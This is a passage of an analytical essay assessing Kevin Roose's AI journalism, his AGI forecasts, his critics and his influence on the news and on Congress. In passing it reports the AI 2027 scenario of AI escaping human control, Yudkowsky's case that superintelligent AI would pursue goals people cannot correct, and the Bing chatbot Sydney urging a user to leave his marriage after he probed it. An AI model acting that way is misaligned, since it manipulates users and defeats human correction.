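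The trend was real, but a trend alone does not establish where it will end. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites Roose's essay while arguing that companies present AGI as the next step for language models with little proof of how large that step would be. Read objected to the term itself, saying that AGI had no accepted, measurable definition and made readers picture Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch. He preferred to compare language models to the printing press, a technology that can transform a society without being a mind. Roose had tried to get around the problem by saying that definitions would not matter much, but without a fixed definition of AGI, it is hard to show that a prediction about it is wrong.

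The third reason was that preparing too much was better than preparing too little. Roose acknowledged that progress might stall for lack of chips or electricity. He thought people should start preparing immediately even if AGI came "in 2036, rather than 2026" (quoted by the prediction tracker AGIRecord). Most of his examples were worth doing anyway, such as modernizing the power grid, improving cybersecurity and teaching students how AI works.

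This is the best of the three arguments because it would hold even if Roose were wrong about the date by a decade. But it falls short of the headline's claim, since someone who thinks AGI is nonsense could support every item on his list. Harder choices, like whether to slow the companies down or how to support people who lose their work, depend heavily on how soon AGI comes and what it can do, and his evidence was weakest on those questions.

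### How far he followed the forecasters and the doomers

Three weeks later, Roose wrote about people with a much more detailed forecast. Kokotajlo, his source from the OpenAI story, had founded the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called AI 2027 that April. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research itself, each generation helping to build the next, until they far exceed human ability by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, nearly everyone dies. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was more than an interesting story, because at each step he and his co-authors had written down what they thought most likely to happen next. In an AI Futures Project reply to critics, they stood by a prediction that 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027.

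Roose's column, "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead," was sympathetic to the forecast but did not adopt its conclusions. He quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast did not seem to have a basis in scientific evidence. He called some of the group's views extreme and mentioned that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. He endorsed the exercise because, if powerful AI really was close, people needed practice in imagining strange futures. That is a much weaker claim than the scenario makes. In his own essay, he had predicted an announcement by a company, but he had not claimed that AI would then improve itself beyond human control within months.

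Kokotajlo's double role also bears on the first premise of the March essay. Much of the alarm that Roose reported came from a fairly small circle of people, many of whom had worked together or read the same writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

The late-April column on model welfare drew on the same access to Anthropic. Model welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that people ought to consider. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in September 2024 to study it. According to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*, his job included asking what abilities would make a system deserve moral concern and what a company should do if its models had them. 80,000 Hours notes that Fish was the first full-time employee at a major AI company to work on this. He told Roose he thought there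 was perhaps a 15 percent chance that Claude or another current system was conscious.

Roose went into the interview with Fish skeptical, but Brookings calls the result sympathetic and says it gave the program "a significant boost." Roose concluded that it was "fine for researchers to study A.I. welfare" as long as this did not take resources away from keeping humans safe, and he said he worried most about people. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told him that testing for consciousness is hard because companies can train a model to say that it has feelings or that it has none. For the same reason, the declarations of Sydney, the Bing chatbot Roose had likened to a moody teenager, could not settle what, if anything, it felt.

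In September 2025 Roose profiled Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades and had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had once told Roose there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. Roose took Yudkowsky's influence seriously, since his writing had helped inspire some founders of the leading labs. He mostly kept his own argument out of the profile and let Yudkowsky make the case that an AI much smarter than people would pursue goals they had not chosen and could not correct.

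But Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to shut the whole effort down, and regarded anything less as failure. Roose never adopted that demand or anything close to that number, and his proposals all assumed that the companies would keep building. He did agree that extinction was worth discussing on the front page of a newspaper, a view several lab chiefs had by then held publicly for more than two years.

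### His position in 2026

By 2026, much of Roose's work on AI was reaching people through Hard Fork. That February, Will Bunch, a columnist at The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), referred readers to a podcast explanation by Roose of what AI was doing to jobs. Roose had not reversed his public position since the March essay, but his emphasis had changed. In 2025 he was trying to persuade skeptics that AI deserved more attention. In June 2026, Roush reported that Roose was leaving to start a media company devoted to AI. The subtitle of Roose's book described a race to create "an Artificial Superintelligence," a system well beyond the human-level AI of the essay.

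Roose's description of the essay became more modest. His website now sums it up as why "we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously," without mentioning a date. He also gained a financial interest in the subject. In 2025 he could tell readers that he was a reporter with no AI investments to promote, but a year and a half later he owned half of the new company, which depended on people wanting to hear about AI twice a week. This interest does not make him wrong, and he had held his view long before he stood to gain from it.

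### The AGI date at the end of 2026

AGIRecord lists Roose's prediction as open, with 2026 as the year AGI was supposed to arrive. This is a little unfair to him, because he predicted that by the end of 2027 a company would claim to have achieved AGI. None of the three labs he covered most closely appears to have made that claim by early December 2026.

AI capabilities have advanced faster than the claims about them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI," the term he prefers, as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Among other things, such a model can prove unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI has now done.

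Amodei's definition also requires a model to do whatever a person working remotely can do with a computer, and the evidence that models can do this is more mixed. Wiblin (2026) reviews a year of signs that AI progress is speeding up and finds them impressive but less decisive than they look. Some of the best attempts to measure how models cope with messy work, he says, are experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He says models still struggle with such work, and he lists the gap between clean tasks and messy ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

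The second premise of the March essay, that the models would keep improving, has come true, and more dramatically than most of Roose's critics expected. The announcement he predicted has not yet come. If it comes in 2027, he will have been right about the event, but that alone won't show that the rest of his argument was correct, because a company can make the claim whenever it finds a definition that suits it.

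### The column on graduates' jobs

On May 30, 2025, in "For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here," Roose argued that AI had begun to replace entry-level workers. He cited a 5.8 percent unemployment rate among recent college graduates and Oxford Economics research that found the unemployment concentrated in technical fields such as computer science, where AI had improved fastest. He also cited executives, including one whose company had stopped hiring junior software engineers. He thought the official figures showed only the beginning of the change.

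Later evidence about programmers tends to support Roose's view. In February 2026, Bunch wrote that entry-level hiring of coders had dropped sharply, and that analysts blamed AI for a significant part of January's unusually heavy layoffs.

Layoffs are a poor test of Roose's column, however, because a company can stop hiring junior workers for years without laying anyone off. The overall unemployment rate can also fail to reflect this, since recent graduates are a small part of the workforce. Weak hiring doesn't prove that AI is the cause either, because tech companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and high interest rates gave them another reason to cut back. Roose was probably right that beginners in a few fields exposed to AI would feel its effects first.

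Roose was also writing in the same week that Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. The national rate was then about 4.2 percent. The period Amodei gave runs until 2030, so his figures are still a forecast.

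## Critics of the coverage and the evidence of its influence

Roose's harshest critics complained that he was too impressed by what AI companies showed and told him. Some also thought this did harm because so many people read the Times.

### The lunch app

In early 2025, Roose wrote a column about the small apps he had built with AI tools, including LunchBox Buddy, which suggested lunches from a photo of the fridge. He called the process "a mind-blowing experience." In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the example was too easy. Code for turning fridge photos into recipes was already on the web, and the AI tools had presumably trained on it. He argued that the app might therefore show only that a system could repeat existing work, while the art of programming lies mostly in making something new.

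Marcus also thought Roose underestimated the last errors, which are usually the hardest to remove. Driverless cars had been mostly right for decades without being good enough. Someone who cannot program will struggle to fix an app when it breaks or to maintain it a year later.

Originality matters less to the column's main claim than Marcus suggests. Roose showed that a person with no training could get software made for his own household, which is true even if similar apps already existed. Originality matters much more to what the column implied about the future of programming, but Marcus's case on that point has weakened because AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which it could not have done by copying. His point about maintenance has held up better, since a column about a newly built app cannot show whether the app will still work a year later. It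 is too early to judge his prediction that big projects would need human software architects for at least another decade or two, since less than two years have passed.

Marcus worried more that readers would discourage children from learning to code, leaving the United States short of programmers. He compared Roose's enthusiasm to Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Nine years later, as far as Marcus knew, AI had not replaced any. No shortage of programmers had appeared by early 2026, when beginners were struggling to get hired, but most of the children he had in mind were still at school.

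In *Introducing Machine Gods*, the post that launched their new podcast, Newton and Roose (2026) name Marcus as a typical skeptic. They suggest that academics who have spent their careers advocating other approaches to AI may have an interest in thinking the industry has gone wrong. This questions Marcus's motives without answering his arguments. They give a better answer elsewhere in the post, recalling that many listeners wrote in to say the hosts' experiments had inspired them to try building things. But people who tried and gave up were probably less likely to write.

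### The word "intelligent"

Defector, a staff-owned sports and culture site, objected to Roose's vocabulary. In a May 2024 column about OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT hold fluent spoken conversations, Roose said that chatbots were arriving with "playful intelligence" and "basic emotional intuition." He found it telling that OpenAI's employees treated the product like a person. Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* compares this to drawing conclusions from the enthusiasm of actors in a phone commercial.

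This objection to the evidence is sound, since a company's staff will naturally show its product at its best. But the piece also accuses Roose of including only one word of caution in the whole article, an "if" about the demo's accuracy. In the passage it quotes at the top, Roose also cautioned that the employees knew they were "summoning statistical predictions from a neural network" and that some of their behavior might be showmanship.

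Defector returned to the subject after Roose's April 2025 column on model welfare, which said that experts were taking AI consciousness more seriously "as A.I. systems grow more intelligent." *Only Kevin Roose’s Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* calls the word "intelligent" an editorial failure and the whole discussion marketing for the companies. It argues that a machine does not become intelligent by getting good enough at math, but it never defines intelligence, and answers the question of what it is with a joke. If the word means the ability to do hard mental work, as AI researchers commonly use it, it has become hard to deny that systems that prove new theorems are intelligent.

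Defector's moral argument is much stronger, and advances in AI ability cannot weaken it. Roose had asked whether AI systems might eventually deserve moral consideration, after noting that people were falling in love with them and that the smartest ones surpassed humans in some domains. Defector asked in response whether a person should lose rights because nobody loves them or wants their advice. They clearly should not, so being clever or lovable cannot be what gives anyone rights. Roose concluded only that the subject was worth studying, but his wording made it easy to mistake greater ability for evidence of consciousness.

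Roose wrote on Bluesky that nobody could be "a serious critic" of AI while "in denial about how useful it is." Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* grants that this is literally true. But its writer thinks Roose was treating all critics as if they thought AI was useless, in order to put much bigger claims beyond dispute, such as that the technology is intelligent and that adopting it is the smart move. The warning is helpful, because a tool can be useful without being safe or a good replacement for an employee. But Roose's sentence claims only that a serious critic can't deny AI's usefulness.

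The piece then proposes that Roose sees life as a matter of picking winners and has picked the rich men behind AI. Its best evidence is his earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency and NFTs, digital ownership tokens whose market later collapsed. That enthusiasm is a fair reason to discount his excitement about new products, but the piece's account of his motives fits some of his work badly. He reported the views of OpenAI's dissenting employees in the Times and interviewed a mother who was suing Character.AI, and neither story helped the companies.

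### Sources and disclosures

Marcus also criticized Hard Fork's early 2025 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that the hosts accepted essentially everything Amodei said. But Newton writes that from the beginning the hosts quizzed executives on "how they planned to build their systems safely." Both descriptions could be accurate, because an interviewer can press hard on safety while taking for granted that the company's systems are as powerful as its chief executive says.

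According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton's boyfriend started work at Anthropic as a software engineer in January 2025, having found the job independently, and the two became engaged in February 2026. Newton writes that his partner does not share confidential information or act as a source, and that they split household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. He links to this disclosure at the top of columns about the AI industry. He does not mention whether his partner holds Anthropic stock, which could matter more than a salary.

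Podcast listeners also heard about the relationship. At the time of the Amodei interview, Marcus complained that Newton had assured them there was no conflict of interest. Newton announced the engagement on Hard Fork, according to *Casey Newton*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry.

The Times also had a conflict of interest. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, as Roose disclosed in his February 2024 column on boring chatbots. The suit gave the paper a financial reason to welcome bad news about both companies, while Newton's household had a reason to hope that their rival Anthropic did well. Neither interest can explain the Sydney column, which came out before the lawsuit and before Newton's partner took the job at Anthropic.

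Disclosure helps an audience account for possible bias, but it does not widen the range of people interviewed. The same limit applies to the new company, whose backers include Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. The hosts promise that these funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions," according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*.

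### "AI realism"

Newton and Roose call their approach "AI realism." They say debate since ChatGPT has swung between skeptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, who think flaws in language models will keep them from superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to advance the technology as fast as possible. The hosts place themselves with the "normal people" in between. They promise "considered uncertainty" and write that neither dystopia nor utopia is inevitable. They also concede that AI has not yet delivered the miracles its executives promised, while people worry about their jobs, their children's chatbots and the data centers going up nearby.

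The two camps on either side of this middle are answering different questions. Marcus and Bender make a claim about what language models can become, while the accelerationists make one about what governments should do. The accelerationists' real opposites are people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want the work stopped, but they do not appear as a pole. Newton and Roose instead promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time." That judgment is defensible, but it puts the hosts much closer to the worried insiders than to the skeptics.

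They add that they have had "doomer moments" but have always resisted being doomer journalists, because coverage that offers only panic makes people feel hopeless. This reason shows concern for the audience, but it would apply equally if the panic were justified.

### Sydney in the Senate

In the 2024 column, Roose listed the effects of his chat with Sydney, including "wall-to-wall news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings" and a craft beer named Sydney Loves Kevin. The news coverage is easy to confirm. Two days after Roose's 2023 column about the chat appeared, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the encounter was perhaps the most prominent example of the new Bing's strange behavior.

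The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*, the transcript of a hearing on September 12, 2023, records one of the mentions in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, with the Times article in front of him, pressed Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to raise Bing Chat's minimum age from 13. "Your chatbot was urging this person to break up his marriage," Hawley said, and he asked whether 13-year-olds should be having such conversations.

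Smith replied that the journalist had spent Valentine's evening "trying to break the system, which he managed to do." He said Microsoft had not envisioned that use and had fixed the problem the next day. He did not mention that a user in India had apparently complained about Sydney months earlier. When he added that the company could learn from real people's experience, Hawley answered, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." Smith would not commit to a higher minimum age because he did not want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra.

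Hawley did not name Roose in the exchange, but the Seattle public radio station KUOW did in its report *I don’t want 13 year olds to be your guinea pig*. The column gave the senator a vivid example that an executive could not easily dismiss. It probably was not the source of his opinion, since he was already arguing that social media companies had harmed children and that AI companies would do the same. He used the story to talk about child safety, and extinction did not come up.

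That difference also helps explain Newton's claim in September 2026 that the Bing conversation "brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream." A week earlier, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) had written that the mainstream had "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy." He credited a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which drew 159 million views, with moving that subject to the center of conversation. The two statements are compatible only if "AI safety" in 2023 mostly meant chatbots behaving badly.

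### News language, polls and what they can show

News coverage of AI became more fearful around the time of the column. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published by 18 popular free news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They used software to label the kind of situation, such as a warning, described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Warnings rose from 37 before the release to 845 after it. Much of that increase reflects the far greater volume of coverage, but warnings also roughly tripled as a share of all labels.

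Two of the researchers then read 400 sentences containing language about danger, half from each period. The share that presented AI itself as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from fraud and other specific abuses, and from vague threats, which roughly doubled. The share of articles mentioning AGI stayed at about 1.9 percent, so the study offers little sign that AGI, Roose's later subject, was coming to dominate the news.

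The study cannot isolate Roose's effect because it divides the year at ChatGPT's release, and the Sydney column falls in the middle of the second half, along with that spring's other events. Ryazanov and colleagues write that their method cannot formally establish causes, though they think the clearest trends almost certainly came from ChatGPT's release. They left out the Times because of its paywall, but its reporting could still reach their sample through other outlets. One of their example sentences comes from an outlet repeating a Times story about Google.

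Times readers were also already familiar with the fear of losing control of AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis of 30 years of the newspaper's coverage that found this concern growing, alongside hope for benefits in areas like healthcare.

Polls have the same problem with timing. On March 8, 2023, three weeks after the column, the policy advocate Merve Hickok told a House panel that Americans were "more concerned than excited about AI," according to CAIDP, the research group she chaired. The Pew Research Center asks Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In December 2022, 38 percent said they were more concerned than excited, and in August 2023, 52 percent did.

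Roose's column came out between those two surveys, but so did GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the one-sentence statement on extinction. In the same period, Hinton left Google and millions of people tried a chatbot themselves. Pew's question is also about daily life, so someone worried about losing a job or being fooled by a fake video would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

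An experiment could isolate the column's influence. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either Roose's account of Sydney or a plain report on the same product, then ask both groups about AI risk immediately and a month later. Such work is fairly uncommon. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that 12.4 percent used survey experiments and 3.2 percent analyzed news media. AGI was almost absent from the empirical work.

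Even a good experiment would show only how the column can affect readers. Measuring its actual effect in 2023 would require survey responses collected from the same people shortly before and after February 16, along with a record of what they read in between. Asking them now would be a poor substitute, because few people can say which article first made them nervous about AI.
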